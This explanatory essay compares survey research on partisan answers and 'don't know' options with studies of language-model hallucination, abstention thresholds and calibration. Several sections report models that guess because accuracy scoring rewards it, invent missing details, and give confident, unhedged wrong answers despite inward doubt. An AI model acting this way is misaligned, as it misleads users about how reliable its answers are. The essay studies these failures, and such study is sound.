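Paying for correct answers changes the first person's reply because cheerleading now costs money. It doesn't change the second person's reply, because they expect to earn the same from either answer and so still choose the one that favors their party. If "don't know" also earns a payment, the second person has a reason to choose it instead. The third person sincerely believes the Democratic answer and gives it in all three conditions.

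### What the payments changed

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in an online survey of 419 Democrats and Republicans in October 2008. A random half got an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer. The researchers valued each entry at about 17 cents. On the eight questions that showed a clear partisan gap without the draw, the draw reduced the difference between the average Democratic and Republican answers by 55 per cent, from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent of the answer scale.

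The second experiment, in 2012, used 795 Democrats and Republicans from Mechanical Turk, who answered by moving a slider. Some earned between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer. Others were also paid for correct answers, but could instead choose "don't know" and earn between a fifth and a third as much.

| Condition | Gap between the parties, as a share of the scale | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
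| Flat fee | 14.5% | |
| Payment for correct answers | 5.8% | 60% |
| Payment for correct answers and DKs | 2.8% | 80% |

When people were also paid for saying "don't know", about 48 per cent of replies were "don't know". Bullock and colleagues put all of these at the same point on the scale, whichever party the person supported, so each one automatically narrowed the gap between the parties. Among people paid only for correct answers, the gap was 5.8 per cent. If the remaining 52 per cent of replies had been just as far apart, the overall gap would have been 0.52 × 5.8, or 3.0 per cent, and the actual gap was almost the same. The extra payment therefore seems to have narrowed the gap by getting people to stop answering, without bringing the remaining answers closer together.

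Still, many of the partisan answers came from people who would admit, for a few cents, that they didn't know. Bullock and Lenz report that when people had a DK option but weren't paid to use it, only 15 per cent of their replies were DKs. The earlier experiments suggested that most people who say "don't know" really are ignorant. Here, many of the people who normally give an answer are also ignorant and aware of it.

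Payment for correct answers didn't uncover hidden knowledge. People stopped favouring their party, but their average answer was still 28 per cent of the scale away from the truth, the same as with the flat fee. Those who said "don't know" knew a little less than those who answered. Before any payment, their answers to the same questions had been about 13 per cent further from the truth.

Effects this large may not be typical. In another pair of experiments that Bullock and Lenz review, paying a dollar or two for each correct answer halved the partisan bias. But *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies that tried various ways of getting people to set their partisanship aside. These methods reduced the measured bias by only about a quarter on average.

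### Answering for the researcher

People who want the money have to give the answer the researcher will mark as correct, even if they believe another. A Republican who distrusts the official unemployment figures could still report them for 50 cents. The payment would then hide a real disagreement, and the smaller gap between the parties' answers would be misleading.

Bullock and Lenz answer one version of this objection, that people assume academics want liberal answers. If so, payment should reduce the gap most when the correct answer favours Democrats. Across seven questions whose answers clearly favoured one party, payment reduced the gap by 7 percentage points when the correct answer favoured Democrats and by 12 when it favoured Republicans. Seven questions aren't many, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one expected.

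This reply doesn't cover people who expect the researcher to rely on official statistics, whichever party they favour. Precise wording helps here. One question asked what share of the population was born abroad "according to the Census Bureau", which someone who distrusts the bureau can answer without pretending to believe its figure.

Rewards are less effective with political rumours. Bullock and Lenz describe an experiment in which Adam Berinsky let some people finish a survey five minutes early if they didn't endorse a rumour. Among Republicans, 42 per cent of those offered this incentive said that Barack Obama was a Muslim, compared with 44 per cent of those who weren't. Either very few of them were cheerleading (giving a partisan answer they didn't believe) or saving five minutes wasn't enough to stop them. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, also conclude that evidence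 of insincere answers on divisive political matters is limited.

Bullock and Lenz consider another limitation of payments more serious. When payments shrink the gap, people may have stopped saying things they didn't believe, or they may have thought about the question more carefully and less selectively, and the experiments can't show which. They do show that the gap in an ordinary survey comes partly from how the survey elicits answers, because paying people a few cents can remove much of it without giving them any new information.

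### When it pays to answer

Rewarding "don't know" responses creates a confidence threshold, the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t points and an error earns nothing. Someone with a probability p of being right expects p points from answering and gets t points from abstaining, so they should answer only if p is greater than t.

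Many exams use an error penalty instead and give nothing for abstaining. To convert one system to the other, subtract t from every score and divide by 1 − t. A correct answer then still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs

L = t/(1 − t)

Replacing credit for abstaining with a penalty for wrong answers changes the expected scores but never the best decision. With t = 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75 points in the first system, and a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, in the second. Someone who is 80 per cent sure should answer in both systems, because they expect 0.80 instead of 0.75 in the first and 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, instead of zero in the second. Someone who is 60 per cent sure should abstain in both, because they would expect only 0.60 from answering in the first and −0.6 in the second.

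| Scoring rule | Credit for abstaining | Equivalent penalty for an error | Confidence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Correction for guessing, four options | 0.25 | 1/3 | 25% |
| Correct minus wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Stricter rule | 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| Very strict rule | 0.9 | 9 | 90% |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the purpose. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A student revising for a test might accept an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right, while an engineer might want at least 99 per cent.

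The calculation also assumes that people care only about their expected score. Many don't, so scores also reflect attitudes to risk, as Lizotte and Sidman point out. Imagine two students who know the same amount, each with an 85 per cent chance of being right on all 20 questions of an exam with a 75 per cent threshold. The bold student answers everything and can expect 17 points, while the cautious one takes the certain credit every time and gets 15. In the version with penalties, the gap is larger because the bold student can expect 8 points and the cautious one gets zero.

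Attitudes to risk could also have affected how people responded to the DK payments. The range of correct slider positions covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had about a one in five chance of paying. When a DK paid a fifth as much as a correct answer, 46 per cent of replies were still DKs. Bullock and colleagues infer that these people thought their chance of being right was barely better than random. But a risk-averse person who saw a 30 per cent chance of being right might also have preferred the certain payment.

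### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Even a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues call guessing a dominant strategy because, whatever the test-taker believes, some answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by scores on well-known tests. A change that makes a model abstain when it would probably be wrong also loses the few correct answers that guessing would have produced. The model's accuracy falls, which gives the developer a reason to drop the change.

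Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests in June 2025 to see how common such scoring was. They took eight from two widely used leaderboards and added SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests out of ten. Even there, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 for not helping the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn a 5 or 6.

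Special tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few of them can outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They would rather change how the main tests are scored.

I find the claim about scoring, which is simple arithmetic, more convincing than the claim about its consequences. Those depend on how strongly developers respond to the scores, which the review doesn't measure. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 both abstained on many SimpleQA questions, even though accuracy is often the main figure reported for that test, so developers evidently have aims besides high accuracy scores.

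### Stating the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose including a scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, in each question. For example, the prompt could state that abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit for a correct answer, and instruct the model to abstain if it is less than 75 per cent likely to be right. Testers could add these rules to existing questions and vary the threshold. A good model would guess only when the rule encouraged it.

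They tested the idea on SimpleQA with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. In the table, the first number in each pair is the model's ordinary score and the second is its score with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to always answer | Correct minus wrong, told that abstaining earns half credit |
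| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points when no rule was stated, but raised every score when one was. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stated rules would encourage developers to adopt such methods.

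The comparison does not isolate the effect of stating a rule, because the check itself also changed. When the rule told models to always answer, they could no longer abstain, so they used the check to pick the better of their two answers. That might have raised accuracy without a stated rule too. The check is worthwhile because the score penalizes errors, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty. With no rule stated, for example, the check raised GPT-5's score of correct minus wrong answers from 5 to 28.

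Stating the rule helped even without any check. Telling the models that abstaining earned half credit raised GPT-5's score (correct minus wrong) from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Both models must have abstained on some questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points their ordinary scores were negative, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 per cent at a penalty of 9.

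Faulty questions make the strictest rule harder to pass. At a penalty of 9, a model breaks even with one error in every ten answers. About 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, which could account for nearly a third of those errors. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain the results at a penalty of 3, where a model breaks even with one error in four.

### One line that changed everything except the threshold

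If a model abstains more when a prompt states a scoring rule, it may be following the rule or just reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon separated these explanations in an experiment with 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of four small open models, taken from three stages of training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording with different thresholds, and half of them added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

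The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 short factual questions. The last three rows are other small models that Moon tested.

| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
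| Mistral 7B, with the line | 30% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Phi-4, with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At the 75 per cent threshold, the added line raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Models that abstained on 93 per cent of questions had little room to abstain more. But the models in the last three rows abstained on about half of the questions and still barely reacted to the threshold, so lack of room can't explain their results. It can't explain the results without the line either.

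The near-total abstention wasn't sensible, even though these models knew few of the answers. Moon estimated each model's chance of being right on each question by asking it whether its answer was true, then correcting the resulting estimate against its actual results. On average, the checkpoints could have answered 46 per cent of the questions at the 50 per cent threshold and been right on 71 per cent of those. With the line, they answered only 7 per cent.

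Moon also looked for pairs of decisions that a model following the rule could not make. If such a model declines a question when the threshold is 50 per cent, its confidence must be below 50 per cent, so it should also decline the question when the threshold is 90 per cent. Without the added line, one checkpoint made inconsistent decisions of this kind on 40 per cent of the questions, and the average was 13.5 per cent. The stated threshold might change a model's confidence, which would explain some of these reversals, but it would be odd for a stricter rule to make a model more confident.

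The models may have been unable to tell how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing them a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, then asking whether to give it or abstain. A model should give an answer that has a 70 per cent chance of being correct when the threshold is 50 per cent, and withhold it when the threshold is 90 per cent. On a scale where a model that ignores the threshold scores 0 and one that follows it perfectly scores 1, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but it showed little of this ability when it had to decide by itself whether to answer.

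Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. With the threshold at 75 per cent, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35 and 10 per cent. Giving the models permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55 per cent. In surveys, too, the introduction to a set of knowledge questions can change how many people say "don't know".

### Stated confidence and actual decisions

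Moon's models were small, and Kalai and colleagues' four larger ones abstained more at higher thresholds. But larger models don't always abstain more when errors are penalised more heavily. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval, in which they told models the penalty for an error, up to 100 points, and asked how confident they were. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent sure. Across three sets of academic and maths questions, the models' abstention rates stayed almost flat as the penalty rose.

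The next table gives the scores of four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, adjusted for the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score if its stated confidence decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
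| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The last column shows the scores when Wang and colleagues counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. Every score improved. GPT-5-nano, for instance, had answered most of the questions at a penalty of 10, though its stated confidence rarely reached the 91 per cent which that penalty requires.

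Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that models know when they are uncertain but don't act on it. All four scores in the last column are still below zero, though, so the models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, meaning it didn't match how often they were right. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence differed from its actual success rate by about 50 percentage points on average. A model this poorly calibrated would lose points even if it followed the rule perfectly.

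Moon's results with small models support the same conclusion. A program that applied the threshold to corrected estimates of each model's chance of being right clearly beat the models' own decisions about whether to answer at the 50 per cent threshold. But the correction depended on the questions. When Moon derived it from trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program answered too often at the 75 per cent threshold and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

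In other experiments, models complied only partly. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues in which leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though not as often as they should have. They made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues, large models also abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions even when the threshold was only 10 per cent. That would be right only if it was less than 10 per cent sure of its answers to nearly half of the questions.

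These models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Until someone tests them, it would be unwise to assume that a model's abstentions follow the threshold stated in the prompt.

### Training a model to abstain

A student who ignores an error penalty gets a lower mark, but ignoring a penalty stated in a prompt has no consequence for a model. Scores affect a model when a developer uses them to choose between versions or as rewards during training. Kalai and colleagues' proposal is meant to change what developers train for, so the fact that models now comply poorly with penalties stated in prompts is not an argument against it.

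Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies and makes similar replies more likely, is the obvious way to teach a scoring rule. The early results are mixed. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained with varying penalties in the prompt responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did much better at high penalties. Training for a single penalty may suit a developer who wants a generally cautious model, but it doesn't produce one that can adjust to a user's needs.

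Che and colleagues found that training a model with the option to abstain can lead it to abstain every time. This probably happens because a model that is wrong most of the time tends to lose points by answering, so it learns to stop answering. Once it always abstains, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it has nothing more to learn from.

Moon tried training with examples instead of rewards. One small model, OLMo 3, learned from examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. It then answered 31 per cent of new questions at the 50 per cent threshold but only 17 per cent at 30 per cent, a threshold it hadn't seen before, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training at four thresholds largely fixed this, and the model answered less as the threshold rose.

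Even that version had not reliably learned to withhold answers. When Moon also asked it to keep its reply to a few words, a request that has nothing to do with how sure it should be, the share of questions it answered at the 75 per cent threshold rose from 5 to 93 per cent.

### People respond to payment too, but not much to its size

People choose "don't know" more often when they are paid for it. In Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, "don't know" made up nearly half of the replies when it earned money, compared with 15 per cent when it earned nothing, though the amount paid made little difference.

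| Payment for a DK, as a share of the payment for a correct answer | Replies that were DKs |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 46% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 33% | 50% |

This looks a bit like Moon's results, where letting the models abstain mattered far more than the reward for abstaining. Moon also describes an experiment called I-CALM, in which models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Moon interprets the results as showing that the existence of the reward matters more than its size.

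The evidence about people is weaker because the payments covered a narrow range. Someone who thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of being right should take any of the three payments for saying "don't know", and someone who is 60 per cent sure should take none of them. The size of the payment should have affected only people in between. Moon's thresholds ran from 50 to 90 per cent, a range over which many more decisions should have changed. A fairer comparison would offer survey respondents 90 per cent of the full payment for saying "don't know", but nobody seems to have done this.

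For now, a score under a stated rule with a high penalty depends on at least three things, which are what a model knows, how well it judges its own chances and whether it follows the prompt. A tester who wants to compare knowledge should state that abstaining earns nothing, because almost any model can follow that rule. To test whether a model can abstain when errors are penalized heavily, the tester should ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check that the model doesn't answer questions at 90 per cent that it declined at 50 per cent.

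## Wrong answers: false beliefs or answers made up on the spot

A correct-or-incorrect score can't show whether a wrong answer reflects a false belief or was made up on the spot. Scoring rules that penalise errors usually can't either, because they deduct as much from someone who firmly believes a falsehood as from someone who picked an option at random. If 30 per cent of people in a poll choose a false answer, some may have guessed, so the result doesn't show that 30 per cent believe it. Calling a language model's false answers "hallucinations" implies that the model made them up, but the score doesn't show that.

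### Three ways to be wrong

A wrong answer can come from a false belief the person already held, from an inference they made on hearing the question, or from a blind guess. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, calls such an inference a "miseducated" guess. For example, someone hearing a true claim about Donald Trump for the first time may say it is false because they think the media are always making up stories about him.

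People can feel certain of an answer they have just inferred. In an earlier survey by Graham, about one in ten people were "very" or "absolutely" certain of a wrong answer about officeholders or the rules of government. One tempting wrong answer was that Nancy Pelosi was the Senate minority leader, a job Chuck Schumer held. People who chose it had probably heard of Pelosi as a leading Democrat and inferred that she held the post.

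Suppose 40 people choose a wrong answer to a four-option question, and a researcher asks them again a month later. If nobody has learned anything in between, people who firmly believed their answer should respond very differently from people who guessed blindly.

| Source of the 40 wrong answers | Same wrong answer again | Another wrong answer | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm false belief | 40 | 0 | 0 |
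| Blind guess | 10 | 20 | 10 |

People who inferred their answer could fall anywhere between these rows, depending on whether they think of the same clue again. The first survey alone gives all of them the same score.

The difference also matters outside the survey, because someone with a firm false belief has to be persuaded to give it up, while someone with no belief only needs the right information. Beliefs held with certainty also seem to influence attitudes more. In *A certainty-weighted, belief-based model of political attitudes*, Li, Pasek and Krosnick (2025) found this for both accurate and inaccurate beliefs when they studied Americans' attitudes to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law known as Obamacare.

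### Opinions about a law that didn't exist

Researchers can rule out prior beliefs by asking about something that doesn't exist. In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether a law the researchers had invented, the 1975 Public Affairs Act, should be repealed.

*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that about a third of people gave an opinion in this and similar American studies. The share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first told people they could say they had no opinion.

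The *Washington Post* asked about the act again in 1995, but told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017) reports that 43 per cent gave an opinion. YouGov later repeated the question in Britain, and Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* notes that men were twice as likely as women to answer. Sturgis and Smith asked about two other invented laws in face-to-face interviews in Britain in 2006.

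| Survey | Gave an opinion |
| --- | --- |
| American studies, no explicit way to opt out | about 33% |
| American studies, "no opinion" offered first | about 10% |
| *Washington Post*, with Clinton's name | 43% |
| YouGov, Britain | 18% |
| Britain, "Monetary Control Bill" | 15% |
| Britain, "Agricultural Trade Bill" | 11% |

The British figures in the last two rows look low partly because people could choose "neither support nor oppose". About a fifth chose it for the monetary bill and a quarter for the trade bill. Including these answers brings both totals to around 35 per cent, close to the American figure of a third. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many people chose the middle option to avoid admitting that they had no idea, so it worked as a weak "don't know" (DK) option.

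An opinion about a law isn't a factual answer, but nobody could have had an opinion about these laws before the interview. Everyone who gave one made it up on the spot, though not at random. When the question mentioned Clinton, Democrats tended to agree with repeal and Republicans tended to disagree. In Britain, Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the trade bill. Sturgis and Smith think people took it for a measure on aid and debt in poor countries, which was in the news at the time.

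Partisan patterns in wrong answers are therefore weak evidence of firm beliefs. A whole group can make up the same answer if its members use the same clue.

Willingness to answer also affected who gave opinions on the two invented bills. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on both. People who knew more about politics were less likely to, though the evidence for this was clear only for the trade bill.

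### Asking people how sure they are

For questions about real facts, researchers have tried to identify false beliefs by asking people how certain they are. Most later work uses the distinction between misinformed and uninformed people that Kuklinski and colleagues drew when studying beliefs about welfare. Misinformed people "firmly hold beliefs that happen to be wrong", as Graham quotes them, while uninformed people who guess hold no factual belief.

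Pasek, Sood and Krosnick (2015), in *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?*, applied this definition in two representative surveys of American adults. Most people were uncertain what the law contained, and confident wrong beliefs were far less common than wrong answers. These confident wrong beliefs were most common on the parts of the law about which prominent people had persistently made false claims. We'd expect this pattern if people had learned the beliefs from somewhere, but not if they were guessing blindly.

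Respondents' stated certainty should separate firm beliefs from blind guesses, because a guesser has little reason to claim to be sure. It is worse at separating beliefs from inferences made on the spot, as the people who were certain about Pelosi show.

Graham tested claims of certainty by asking the same people again. The five surveys covered government budgets, political controversies, the economy, science and Covid-19. Each person gave their best answer and said how certain they were, which let Graham express their belief as a probability.

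| First survey | Average probability given to the same answer later |
| --- | --- |
| 100% certain and correct | about 0.95 |
| 100% certain and wrong | about 0.75 |

On a question with two options, 0.5 would mean having no idea. People who had been certain of a falsehood therefore still leaned towards it on average, but many had lost their certainty. Their beliefs were about as unstable as those of people who were certain of falsehoods that no party promotes, such as that lasers work by focusing sound waves. Even people who were completely certain that global temperatures had not risen gave very unstable answers to that question. Graham concludes that wrong answers given with certainty are mostly inferences and that less certain ones are close to blind guesses.

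One problem with this test is that someone who starts at 100 per cent can only go down. But people who were certain and correct also started there, and they barely moved. Some people may also have learned the truth between surveys, but this probably can't explain most of the drop, because few would have come across news about lasers or the size of electrons in that time.

The average of 0.75 could mean that everyone's confidence fell to 0.75, or that half of them stayed completely certain and half fell to 0.5. In the second case, half of the certain wrong answers would have been firm false beliefs. So the average shows that a certainty scale counts too many people as misinformed, but not how many really are.

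The way researchers ask about certainty also affects the result. Graham had some people read four short stories about someone answering a question on petrol prices and guess how certain that person was, then told them which level of certainty was most appropriate. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made the measured false beliefs about 40 per cent more stable, so some of the instability had come from people using the certainty scale differently each time.

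### How survey questions widen partisan gaps

People who don't know an answer often guess in their party's favour, so surveys that encourage guessing widen the partisan gap, which is how much more often people answer correctly when the right answer suits their party. Shen and colleagues found this in an experiment that varied four features common in commercial polls: leaving out a "don't know" option, mentioning that "some people believe" the false answer, adding background information, and not discouraging guesses.

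| Version of the questions | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- |
| All four features | 35 points |
| Without "some people believe" | 38 points |
| Also with a DK option and guessing discouraged | 21 points |
| Also without background information | 22 points |

The gap fell only when the researchers added a "don't know" option and discouraged guessing. They made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

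The features make the partisan gap two-thirds larger, raising it from 21 points to 35. Shen and colleagues put the increase at 40 per cent in an earlier version of their paper, but that is how much the gap shrinks when the features are removed.

These gaps are also much larger than usual because the questions were so politically charged. In *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, Roush and Sood (2022) analysed 187 questions with partisan implications from 47 surveys and found an average gap of 6.5 points. About 30 per cent of the gaps ran opposite to the expected direction.

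In another experiment, Shen and colleagues asked about 2,000 people whether unemployment had gone up or down since the 2010 midterm elections, changing only a political reminder in the question. One version mentioned that Republicans had regained control of Congress in those elections, and the other that Democrats had kept the Senate. The partisan gap was 4 points with the Republican reminder and 20 with the Democratic one. Neither reminder contained information about unemployment, so the difference must come from how people produced their answers. Some may have inferred the answer from the party named, and others may have been answering to support their own party.

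Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and counted a correct answer as knowledge only if the person was completely confident. This reduced the gap from 22 points to about 10. The new scores were also more closely related to education, political interest and voting, with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the best multiple-choice version and 0.11 for the version with all four features. This suggests that the new scores measured knowledge better.

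A second survey gives weaker support. To meet its standard for knowing an answer, people had to be completely confident in the right option and give every other option a zero. The partisan gap nearly disappeared on three of the four questions, but no more than about 2 per cent of people on either side met the standard on those questions, which left little room for a gap. With all four questions combined, the gap didn't shrink at all.

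### Questions a model can't answer

A similar distinction is useful for language models, whether or not they have beliefs in the human sense. Here, a model's false belief means a false answer that it gives consistently and with high confidence, however the tester words the question. Other hallucinations are inferences from clues in the question or nearly random choices.

Some tests of language models use questions like the survey question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without saying what the dog weighs. The questions fall into six groups, and a definite answer means something different in each. The right-hand column gives an interpretation that isn't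 part of the test.

| Problem with the question | What a definite answer may reflect |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody knows the answer | An invention |
| It assumes something false | Going along with the user |
| The answer has changed since training | A fact that used to be true |
| It depends on personal views | One view stated as fact |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | An assumption about the detail |
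| The user's meaning is unclear | A choice between meanings |

A low overall score doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. A model may have correctly learned an answer that is now outdated, whereas to give a dose for a dog whose weight it hasn't been told, it has to make up the weight.

Training models to reason made them worse at this test. Two models with this training correctly abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the versions without it. They often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Someone who read only the final answer would have taken it for a firm belief. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

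*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 240 questions designed to be unanswerable. Some ask about invented people, works or events, such as who painted a mural in the civic hall of a town called Alderport. Others combine plausible details into an unsupported relation, or leave out information needed to choose between two possibilities. The researchers mixed these with 960 ordinary questions and told models they could abstain. The table shows five of the nine models they tested.

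| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on ordinary questions | Ordinary questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 33% | 28% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 6% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94% | 4% | 44% |

If the Alderport mural doesn't exist, a model that names its painter can't be repeating a falsehood it learned about the mural. It must have made up the name in response to the question. Asking differently can prevent many of these answers. Shortening the instructions raised Llama's abstention rate on the unanswerable questions from 11 to 73 per cent, much as offering survey respondents a "no opinion" option did for questions about the Public Affairs Act. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions from 41 to 37 per cent.

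A model that abstains on questions about invented subjects may still answer when it doesn't know a real fact. Mistral gave only 13 false answers to the 213 unanswerable questions in the final test, but got 453 of the 867 ordinary ones wrong. Some of those 453 may have been correct but worded differently from the listed answers, because a program marked them by comparing the text. Even so, Mistral seems to have been much better at recognizing invented subjects than real facts it didn't know.

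The model may have recognised the style of the invented questions. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program to tell unanswerable questions from ordinary ones using only patterns of letters and words. Given one random question of each kind, the program picked out the unanswerable one 98 per cent of the time. A model could use the same patterns without assessing its own knowledge.

### Asking a model again

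Testers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly, as Graham did with people. Starting a new conversation each time prevents earlier answers from affecting later ones, which is an advantage over repeated surveys of people.

The attempts have to include some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a model chooses words other than the most probable one. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so it should give the same answer every time, even if that answer is a guess. Suppose a model gives one date a 2 per cent probability of being a stranger's birthday and every other date less. At temperature zero, it will always name that date, and its guess will look like a firm belief. At a higher temperature, it will name many different dates.

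Meng and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so their results can't separate errors that stay the same across attempts from errors that vary. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, in which a model abstains unless two attempts agree, gives a rough idea of the share of each. The figures below are derived from GPT-5's published scores without a stated scoring rule.

| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Ordinary answers | Left after the check | Share left |
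| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 49% of questions | 42% | 86% |
| Wrong | 44% of questions | 14% | 32% |

Requiring GPT-5 to give a consistent answer twice eliminated about two-thirds of its errors and one in seven of its correct answers, so most of the errors don't look like firm false beliefs. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make errors on facts that rarely appeared in training, where training gives little basis for favoring one false answer over another.

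The remaining third is probably an overestimate of GPT-5's false beliefs. A model that gives an answer 60 per cent of the time will give it twice in a row 36 per cent of the time, so some errors that vary will look consistent over two attempts. A model that keeps giving the right answer to one of SimpleQA's faulty questions will also look consistently wrong.

A model can also give the same answer repeatedly because it makes the same inference each time. For example, it might always say that an obscure person with an Italian name was born in Rome. A tester could check this by asking about an invented person with a similar name. If the model still says Rome, its original answer probably came from the name rather than from anything it learned about the real person.

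### When the question leaves out the subject

To test inference, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions in full and again without the main subject. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the shorter version asked only which tribe "this chief" belonged to.

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34 per cent of the shortened questions. Of the answers they gave, 52 per cent were wrong, compared with 39 per cent for the full questions. In 97 cases, about two-fifths of the wrong answers to shortened questions, the same model answered the full question correctly, so false beliefs are unlikely to explain these errors.

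The wording gave users little warning. Only 6 per cent of the answers to shortened questions mentioned the missing information or said what the model had assumed. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27 per cent of wrong answers to shortened questions and 22 per cent of wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across both versions, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers carried no hedge.

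| | Hedged | Not hedged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Correct answers | 11.1% | 88.9% |

Sadi and colleagues use a measure called AUROC to summarise how well the wording of answers separates correct ones from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

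We can calculate a simple version of the score from the table. The wrong answer is the only hedged one in 22 per cent of pairs (0.247 × 0.889), and the correct answer is the only hedged one in 8 per cent (0.111 × 0.753). The other 70 per cent are ties, so the score is 0.22 + 0.70/2 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues also separated emphatic answers from plain ones and got 0.56. A user who ignored every hedged answer would reduce the error rate only from 44 to 40 per cent.

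Models also leave out hedges when they are right, so an unhedged wrong answer isn't strong evidence of a firm false belief. Only 2 per cent of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Most were plain statements, and the instructions asked the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have made hedging less likely. The study also ran each question only once, at temperature zero, so its results can't show which errors were stable.

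### Stated confidence and calibration

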